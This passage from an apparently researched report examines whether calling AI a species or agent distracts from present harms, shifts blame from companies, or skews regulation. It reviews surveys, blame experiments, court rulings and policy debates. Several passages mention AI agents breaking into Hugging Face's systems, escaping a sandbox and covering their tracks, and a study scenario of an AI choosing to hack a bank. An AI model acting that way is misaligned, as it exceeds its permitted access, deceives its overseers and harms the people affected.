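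Six of the seven estimates are positive, so extinction headlines, if anything, made people slightly more worried about present harms, although only the first estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That drop is consistent with distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the estimate for impact was slightly positive. Its unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so even a drop of a quarter of a point would be hard to reconcile with that result.

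Those two impact results differ by more than chance would easily explain. Half of the second sample was British, which may have mattered. Participants in the second experiment also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but one negative result out of seven is weak evidence that fear of a machine species distracts people from present harms.

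Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes qualified her conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

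The design has two limitations. Participants did not have to choose between dangers and could rate every one nine out of ten, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose. Like most experiments in this field, these also tested fear of catastrophe rather than species framing.

### Which messages make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 message test that did force people to choose, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how the public responds to AI risk. They and their co-authors say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to find that such warnings fail.

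They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

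Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children did well whatever their wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked worst or second-worst with most demographic groups, and only fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience, but say they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

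Each theme had three messages, so one bad sentence could greatly lower its score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The test also measured what people found persuasive, not what they did afterward. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Even so, the result is a problem for the distraction argument. If extinction messages are the least effective of the six at moving people to act, they are unlikely to be drawing many people away from campaigns about jobs or child safety. The result is just as much a problem for the defense of species framing that says frightening descriptions of AI create demand for oversight.

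Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's death. The lawsuit over his death, which alleged that the product was defective, seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than two years of extinction warnings had. Trippenbach and colleagues note that search data are volatile. Their data also end a year before Coxon's resignation, and extinction may have become a stronger theme since.

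### Why worries about AI may reinforce each other

Some opponents of the distraction argument go further and say that worrying about one danger from AI usually makes people worry more about others. Someone who learns of a new way a technology could be dangerous does not normally conclude that the old dangers have shrunk, and may trust its makers less. Swoboda and colleagues add that extinction is such a broad risk that taking it seriously means considering many routes to it. They also think it would be risky for a company to talk up future catastrophe to escape today's rules, because frightened voters and politicians would probably want more regulation now.

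AI's low rank among public concerns makes this more plausible. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. An issue ranked that low probably has more to gain from any publicity than to lose from disagreement over which of its dangers should take priority.

The remedies can also overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that the anger could instead produce only age limits and symbolic bans.

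Swoboda and colleagues base part of their case on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found few signs that the extinction warnings of that spring had reduced the attention or money going to AI ethics groups. Searches for most of the prominent ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose. In a statistical model of the search data, most effects of interest in extinction were close to zero. Interest in copyright fell slightly, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about as much. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million that August, more than twice its previous grant.

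This was weak evidence even at the time, as Grunewald acknowledged. ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, and the ethics groups might have gained even more without the warnings. The warnings were also only a few months old, and foundations often take longer than that to change their priorities.

Narayanan's change of mind may count for more, because he had once accepted the distraction argument. In April 2025, he responded to the Zurich experiments by writing that he had been wrong about the argument and had dropped it more than a year earlier. He thought distraction had not materialised either in individuals' opinions or in the work of the coalitions that lobby for policy. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

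Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs remain. Concern about bias and concern about losing control of AI can both grow, but engineers' time is limited. People who worry mainly about bias will want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while those who worry mainly about a system escaping control may think this does nothing for their problem and want the same engineers to work on something else.

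### News coverage, parliaments and research

Reading five headlines once is a poor substitute for following months of news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of warnings in AI stories rose as much as threefold after ChatGPT's release. References to unspecified AI "risks" or "dangers" also became more frequent. Readers can take these phrases to mean extinction or fraud, so the phrases do not clearly draw attention to either. But if repeated warnings slowly change people's priorities, or wear people out, a single-session experiment would miss it. Researchers would have to follow the same people over many months, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

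The people who warn about AI in newspapers may also have little influence over what legislators do. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles published after ChatGPT's release by whether they emphasised short-term or long-term risk, and concluded that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate.

Legislators' time is easier to study, because parliaments keep transcripts. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what members said about AI and work. Speeches on this topic became more common but still made up less than 1 percent of the total in 2026. Of the responses that members mentioned, 55.2 percent involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8 percent regulating or restricting it, 20.6 percent training, and 2.3 percent compensating workers.

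Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so their data cannot show whether those speeches displaced any about work. The data do show that an everyday concern gained parliamentary time during the years when extinction warnings became commonplace. They also suggest that the wish to promote AI competes with regulation. Members mentioned promoting AI more than twice as often as restricting it, and conservative, liberal and radical-right parties were especially keen on promotion. A member who sees AI mainly as a source of growth may neglect rules on workplace surveillance even without thinking of AI as a new species.

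*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety community, which studies deceptive systems and existential risk, or the ethics community, which studies present harms such as bias. Co-authorship records contain no information about funding, so the two communities could be competing for one budget, as critics might conclude, or could just as easily have separate funders.

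The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

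The distraction argument is most plausible for institutions, because they face trade-offs that individuals can avoid. A person can fear both extinction and deepfakes, but if a government on a fixed budget moves its few AI specialists to testing frontier models, the office that polices credit scoring loses them. If new money funds the frontier work, that office need not lose anyone. Budgets and staffing records would show which has happened, but no published study appears to have used them for this purpose.

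## Whether describing AI as an agent moves blame away from companies

People who worry about present harms as much as ever can still blame the wrong party for them. According to the accountability argument, people who think of an AI system as an actor with its own intentions will blame it for the damage it does and ask less of the company that built or sold it. Critics make this argument more often about the words "agent" and "rogue" than about "species", but it also applies to species framing, because anyone who regards AI as an alien mind already regards it as something that acts.

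### The accountability argument

Weidinger and colleagues made this argument in 2021, before ChatGPT, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, and called the danger an "accountability shift". If a language system seems to have intent and an identity, they wrote, people may view it "as if it were responsible for its actions" and overlook its developers' duties. This was a conjecture, and they noted that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language systems.

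Critics revived the argument in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Writers described the episode with phrases such as "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination". *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) lists these phrases among the "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and derail legal and policy frameworks, along with "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. A person who hallucinates has temporarily stopped perceiving the world correctly. A language model predicts plausible text whether or not it is true, so the word makes a permanent weakness of the product seem temporary. A customer who thinks the weakness is temporary may not ask whether the company should have sold the product in that condition.

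Salvaggio's *The System From Nowhere* (2026) objects to describing AI as a spontaneously emerging force, because this leaves out the people who designed the system. In *When you talk to your pet brick, does it talk back?*, the think tank CEPA argues that talk of a machine's intent moves liability from the programmer to the "rogue AI". CEPA imagines a developer saying, "I didn't misprogram the AI tool; it went rogue, so I'm not responsible." In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr likewise argues that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

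Archer and Suhendra (2026) object to "rogue" for a different reason in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a language model carries forward whatever plan its instructions and context have set in motion. Unlike a person, it cannot step back when events make the plan absurd, so it cannot take responsibility for the plan as its own. If they are right, blaming the model is a mistake about what kind of thing it is, regardless of how that affects its maker.

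The accountability argument holds only if describing AI as an actor makes people blame the machine more and, as a result, blame the company less. But people who blame one party more don't always blame another less. A parent who grows angrier with a reckless driver may stay just as angry with the firm that hired him.

### Who people blame when an AI hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people assign responsibility in five studies built on one story. A man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out on its own that hacking is the most efficient way to do this and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. British and American participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame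 every party heavily or none at all.

In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and Brown 45. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent and foreseeability most often, and autonomy next. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the fourth added the company that had developed it. The average ratings for blame were as follows:

| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
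|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer had skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the method itself, it received about 27 more points of blame and the user about 37 fewer, so blame clearly does move from a person to a machine that acts on its own. But giving the machine still more independence had no further effect. In the third story, which is the closest of the five to the fears behind species framing, the system develops a desire for power and decides to pursue money to gain it. Yet the ratings barely differ from those for a system that misinterprets a vague request.

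The developer's blame ratings count more strongly against the accountability argument. In both stories that included the company, participants blamed it more than the AI, and about equally whether the AI had followed orders or acted independently. Adding the company did not significantly reduce the blame on the AI. It did reduce the blame on the user, from 50 to 36, even though the new version also said that Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will answer for a sufficiently autonomous system.

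That conclusion is a little too reassuring. The developer had behaved badly in both stories, so the ratings don't show how people would judge a company that had tested its product with reasonable care. Such a company would be the defendant most likely to argue that the AI surprised everyone. Participants also rated a developer that had skipped tests as less able to foresee the hack (62 points) than one that had seen the warning and ignored it (81 points). A company that skipped tests might try to exploit this difference, although negligence depends on what a defendant should have foreseen, not only on what it knew.

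When the instruction was vague, people also blamed the AI less than a human in the same role. In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave an instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the instruction was only to generate money, Brown received 94 points of blame for choosing to hack, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. The AI received 26 points for giving that instruction, about half of what Brown had received.

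The fifth study complicates critics' usual advice to describe the machinery instead of a mind. It described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and a software tool that carried them out. In the story where the AI chose to hack, this more technical description lowered the blame on the user from 50 to 28, while both components still received plenty of blame. The study included no developer, so the result may not apply to companies. It does suggest that describing an AI's components can reduce the blame placed on humans, just as a metaphor can.

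### What mock jurors did with the machine's share of fault

Rating blame on separate scales is a poor model of a trial, because an American jury that apportions fault has to divide 100 percent among the parties. An AI system is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages, so it cannot be one of those parties. Real verdicts therefore do not show whether jurors would have blamed the AI, or whom they blamed in its place.

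Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, who each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. After some training in the legal tests for negligence, the jurors divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide 100 percent of the fault again among the other three.

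At the first stage, 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their cases. They did so far more often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, where the company had helped cause the harm, than in the other two, where it had not. Some reasoned as the critics fear. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 percent but said the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

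Nguyen and colleagues measure blame leakage to the victim or user in two ways, which three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate well. All three started with the same division of fault and finished with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's final answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | excluded |
| Second juror's final answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | excluded |
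| Third juror's final answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | excluded |

Under the absolute measure, leakage is the total share of blame that the victim and the user gain between the two stages. This assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share, as the first juror decided. Leakage is zero for the first juror, 8 points for the second and 25 for the third. The third figure exceeds the AI's original 15 points because the company's share also fell, from 40 to 30.

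The proportional measure counts less blame as leaked. Under this measure, everybody's share should grow by the same factor once the AI is gone, so each original share is divided by 0.85. That gives the victim about 12, the company 47 and the user 41. The second juror gave exactly this answer, so no blame leaked by this measure. The third juror still put about 17 points too many on the victim and user together.

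Jurors blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 case judgments that passed the researchers' attention checks. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of those 97 judgments (73 percent). It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of the 95 judgments for which the calculation was possible (27 percent). Nguyen and colleagues ignored small differences, so rounding does not explain either result.

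The 73 percent figure assumes that a company must answer for everything its AI does, a legal view the jurors had not been asked to adopt. About a quarter of the judgments that blamed the AI came from the two stories in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm, and a juror could reasonably refuse to pass the AI's share of the blame to the company in those cases. The 27 percent figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards users and victims, which happened in about one in fifteen of all 389 judgments.

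The comparison also lacks a control group that read about the same accidents with the AI described as a tool. Some of the shift in blame away from companies may have little to do with AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of the injured people.

### What leakage can cost a victim

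Suppose the writer whose manuscript was leaked lost $100,000 and sued under comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault. The writer would have recovered $90,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share, but would recover only $75,000 under the third juror's division.

The effect is worse in states where each defendant pays only its own share. The company's bill falls from $55,000 to $30,000, and the user's rises from $35,000 to $45,000. If the user, an editor who pasted the manuscript into an AI system, has no money, the author collects $30,000 instead of $55,000. This is one juror's answer, and an unusually harsh one, but it shows how misplacing a few percentage points of blame saves a solvent company money.

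Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who have each been careless with generative AI. Under this rule, the victim may collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. The author could then demand all $75,000 from the company, which would have to recover the user's share itself. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already has such a rule for companies liable for the same damage.

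In the last stage of the experiment, the researchers explained joint and several liability to some of the jurors and showed them its financial consequences. This made almost no difference to whether they found the company at fault, which weakens the objection that jurors who knew the rule might invent a little fault on the company's part to make sure somebody paid. The rule cannot make the company pay for blame that jurors assign to the victim, though, because the victim's share is deducted from the award first.

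### Whether the words themselves matter

Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI system did, and Nguyen and colleagues changed who was allowed to bear fault. Neither experiment varied the description of the AI while keeping the facts the same, so the results show that people sometimes blame machines, but not that the word "agent" causes them to.

Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how far they believed that the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. If people blame machines because someone has persuaded them that machines have minds, the jurors who saw more of a mind should have assigned the AI more fault. The correlations were only 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, where 1 is a perfect match, and both were compatible with no relationship. This counts against the simple form of the accountability argument but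 doesn't refute it, because the questions were about everyday systems and not the ones in the stories. Two thirds of the jurors also rated the capacity for feeling at zero, which left little variation to measure. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo that found the opposite: people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

People can hold a machine partly responsible without believing it has a mind. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which participants judged a driver who used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants gave the AI assistant some of the responsibility for what happened, even though they insisted it was only a tool.

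Direct tests of wording have given mixed results. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser whose incorrect medical advice cost someone money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in humanlike terms, or an AI described in mechanical terms. Whether the adviser was human affected how people assigned responsibility, but humanlike versus mechanical wording had no significant effect by itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a study by Petersen and Almor in which framing an AI as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators.

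There is even some evidence that people who blame the machine also tend to blame its maker. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) compared the reasons people gave for their judgments of harmful algorithms. Those who stressed the system's own role in the decision blamed its developers more, while those who thought it senseless to blame a machine blamed the developers less. This correlation may only show that some people are readier than others to blame anyone, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the accountability argument were right.

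Commentary on the 2026 incidents fits this finding. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents "escaped their sandbox" and tried to cheat and cover their tracks. Critics of agent talk would object to that sentence, yet Slabe calls for a new criminal offence for companies. The states suing OpenAI likewise use "rogue" as an accusation against the company. When a machine is described as out of control, many people ask who released it. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, Klonick (2026) objects to the hype for a different reason, that it steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

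Delegating a task to a machine seems to protect people from blame more reliably than describing the machine as an agent. In the experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people judged someone who had delegated a task more leniently after a bad outcome if the task had gone to a machine rather than to another person. Participants who delegated did not exploit this leniency, but companies with legal advice might. If delegation is the main reason blame shifts, changing how we describe AI will do little to prevent it.

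### How courts and legislators have treated "the AI did it"

Air Canada has already tried something close to this defence, and lost. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline after a grandmother's death in 2022. Its chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which contradicted the policy elsewhere on the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

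In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline's argument to mean that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case matters mainly as an example of an adjudicator firmly rejecting the argument.

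California has gone further with AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it forbids them to argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that advertises its product as an agent, a creature or a new species still cannot use that defence in a California court.

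Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act also assigns no blame to the machine. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in certain discrimination cases over automated decisions, the law divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

Calling an AI an agent could even increase a company's liability. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however independently the employees acted. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64 percent, above the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. The fault assigned to the employee therefore increased the employer's liability. If American courts treated AI systems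 the same way, any fault a jury assigned to an AI would be added to the company's share.

AB 316 still allows the line of argument that mattered most in the mock-juror experiment. A defendant in California can contest causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was at fault, including the user or the victim. OpenAI's misuse defence against the Raines is one such argument.

Outside the courtroom, people can also shift responsibility onto users without describing AI as an agent. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* gives the example of energy use, which published statistics often express per query or per generated video. Readers learn to worry about their own habits, such as thanking a chatbot, while companies design products that encourage more use by suggesting a follow-up question after each answer.

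## Whether rules made for a superintelligence worsen ordinary risks

Fear of a machine species could do damage even if the public stayed worried about present harms and juries always blamed the right company. A government might let only a few licensed companies build powerful AI because it fears that an uncontrollable system will otherwise emerge. If no such system was ever coming, the government would have made those companies very powerful to prevent a threat that didn't exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a species largely because they worry about harmful remedies like this one.

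### Why the two views recommend opposite measures

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor trace the disagreement to different views of the main danger. People who expect a superintelligence fear the system itself and want humanity to unite against it, which means concentrating power and controlling the technology centrally. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorists, governments that undermine democracy and, most commonly, businesses that magnify inequality. They think the best defence is to keep power and resources spread out, which often means making capable AI more widely available.

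Each side's remedy therefore worsens the risk that worries the other. Central control concentrates power, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, while wide availability could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control.

Legislators usually compromise on disagreements like this, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work here. A government could, for example, license the developers of the largest models and leave everyone else alone. People who fear a superintelligence would object that the exemption leaves some developers unchecked, while those who fear monopoly would object to a licence that favours the biggest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor do support compromise in research funding, where money can go to both sets of questions. In their later guide, they warned that mixing the two worldviews risks inconsistency, because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society.

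### Why probability estimates do not settle it

A legislature could instead estimate how likely each future is and choose the policy with the highest expected value. To find a policy's expected value, it would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

In an invented example, licensing is worth +100 if a dangerous superintelligence is coming, because it helps contain the superintelligence, and −10 if AI is normal technology, because it entrenches large companies. If p is the probability of the superintelligence, the expected value of licensing is 100p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. A legislator should therefore vote for licensing if they put p at 20 percent, but against it if they put p at 2 percent. A duty to publish safety tests that is worth +5 in either future is a good idea whatever p is.

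Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has good grounds for choosing either 2 percent or 20 percent. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, as they did at Chuck Schumer's Senate forum.

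The values are just as doubtful. Some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would also prevent all future lives. If they value containment at +10,000, licensing becomes worthwhile once p exceeds one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access to AI might make catastrophe more likely, in which case the +100 should be negative.

They also object on moral grounds, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. They want lawmakers to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. In the invented example, the duty to publish safety tests meets that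 standard, but licensing doesn't.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, rejects this reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply, argues that forecasters disagree wildly about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project also notes that in early 2020 many people dismissed a global coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

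This is a good argument against doing nothing and against treating uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't supply the missing number. A legislature that fully accepts it still has to decide whether the benefits of licensing in particular outweigh its drawbacks.

### Nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy for any measure that limits how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are export controls on hardware or software, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

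They expect such measures to reduce competition. Fewer developers would remain, so more hospitals, banks and schools would build their products on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it at once. The computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s exploited this kind of uniformity. Similarly, if most lenders relied on a licensed model that consistently misjudged self-employed people's incomes, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refused could not simply try another. Independent safety research would also become harder, since only the licensed companies' own researchers would have deep access to the best models.

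These rules also depend on limiting who can build or obtain advanced models, and those limits may not hold. Many organisations share their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. Someone could also steal or leak the weights of a restricted model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to respond with increasingly intrusive enforcement and to neglect defences that would still work if the limits failed.

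This is a forecast, since Narayanan and Kapoor have no example of an AI licensing system that concentrated a market in this way. A few companies already dominate the most advanced AI without needing a licence, so it is hard to say how much licensing would add to the concentration. They also don't object equally to every restriction. They have since called export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and said that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They were then responding to rumours of an executive order, which President Trump issued in June 2026.

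### Resilience

Their alternative is resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. It involves acting in advance at the places where harm would occur, rather than on the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud anyway, and they work equally well against a human fraudster. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the customer designed the sequence with AI.

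The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind. The second builds the capacity to make good policy through research on risks, technical expertise in government, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The third provides more direct safeguards, including early warning systems, reports of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. The fourth would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

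Narayanan and Kapoor hope both sides can agree to everything except the last group of measures, which includes open releases. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. So although they call the tension between the two worldviews "inescapable", by their account it affects only a limited part of what they want governments to do.

### Four measures under both views

Comparing four measures under each view makes it easier to see where the conflict lies:

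| Measure | If AI is normal technology | If a superintelligence may be coming |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Outsiders can check what companies claim about safety | Governments can see dangerous progress before it is complete |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which systems fail and how | Warnings arrive while the systems are still weak enough to control |
| Licensing of developers | A few companies gain power, and many products share the same flaws | Governments have fewer developers to supervise |
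| Open-weight release | Rivals, defenders and researchers gain access | Nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous |

Transparency and incident reporting help in both columns, while licensing and open-weight release each help in one and do harm in the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors confirmed this agreement in a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all want a legal duty on frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, prompt public disclosure of safety incidents, and legal protection for outside researchers who test a company's models without its permission. The AI Futures Project had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

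People who expect a superintelligence consider transparency important. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for an international agreement, relies on it. According to the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, participating countries would let one another see all their AI research and use what they learned to decide on further rules.

However, a transparency law can still address only one side's concerns. The joint statement is about frontier developers, so a law that followed it exactly would not cover the sepsis tool, and neither would any other frontier rule. Disclosure would help with ordinary risks only if the legislature extended it to companies that sell AI for medicine, credit or hiring, even if their models are small.

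### Whether liability and consumer law are part of the conflict

Lawsuits over ordinary harms mostly don't conflict with rules made for a superintelligence. If the Raines win their case against OpenAI, the company will have to pay for an unsafe design, but this would not spread powerful models more widely or give the government control over who may build them. A state can also sue over false safety claims without taking a view on superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can want both lawsuits to succeed, and may even hope that they will make the company more careful.

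In another example, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI-written search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court did not have to predict what AI would become. Schneier places the case in a long dispute over whether internet companies resemble newspapers, which are liable for what they print, or phone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say.

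One marginal exception is liability for open-weight models. If a developer had to pay for anything strangers did with a model it had given away, it would probably stop giving models away, and the liability rule would work much like a ban. The EU's new directive avoids part of this problem by exempting non-commercial open-source software.

Licensing could also weaken liability directly. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that a clause in the federal medical device statute bars many state-law suits over the safety of high-risk devices that have federal approval. If Congress put a similar clause in an AI licensing law, a family suing over harm from a chatbot could lose its claim because the government had approved the chatbot. That would be a clear case of a rule for frontier AI reducing ordinary regulation. But it would depend on the clause, and Congress could just as easily provide that a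 licence is no defence.

The conflict is already visible in competition law, which is closely related to the three kinds of ordinary regulation but not one of them. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives were predicting the end of the world and asking for an antitrust exemption as a reward. He wanted instead to make them liable for what their bots do. An exemption would let rival companies agree to slow down, which might help against a superintelligence. If its terms were loose enough, it might also help them agree on prices.

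Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports the claim that superintelligence policies could worsen ordinary *risks*, such as concentrated economic power, more than the claim that they displace ordinary *rules*. The law professor Paul Ohm reads their work similarly. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, he explains that they object to overly aggressive AI safety laws, but not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

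### How far Narayanan and Kapoor support ordinary regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor hold a more mixed position than critics of species framing often imply when they cite the two as campaigners for stronger sectoral rules and more lawsuits.

They do think that governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI with serious consequences. They approve of the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They also prefer liability to attempts to calculate risks in advance, which they think suit AI poorly. But they say liability has "important limitations". The cause of the harm is often uncertain, as the Raines may find, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

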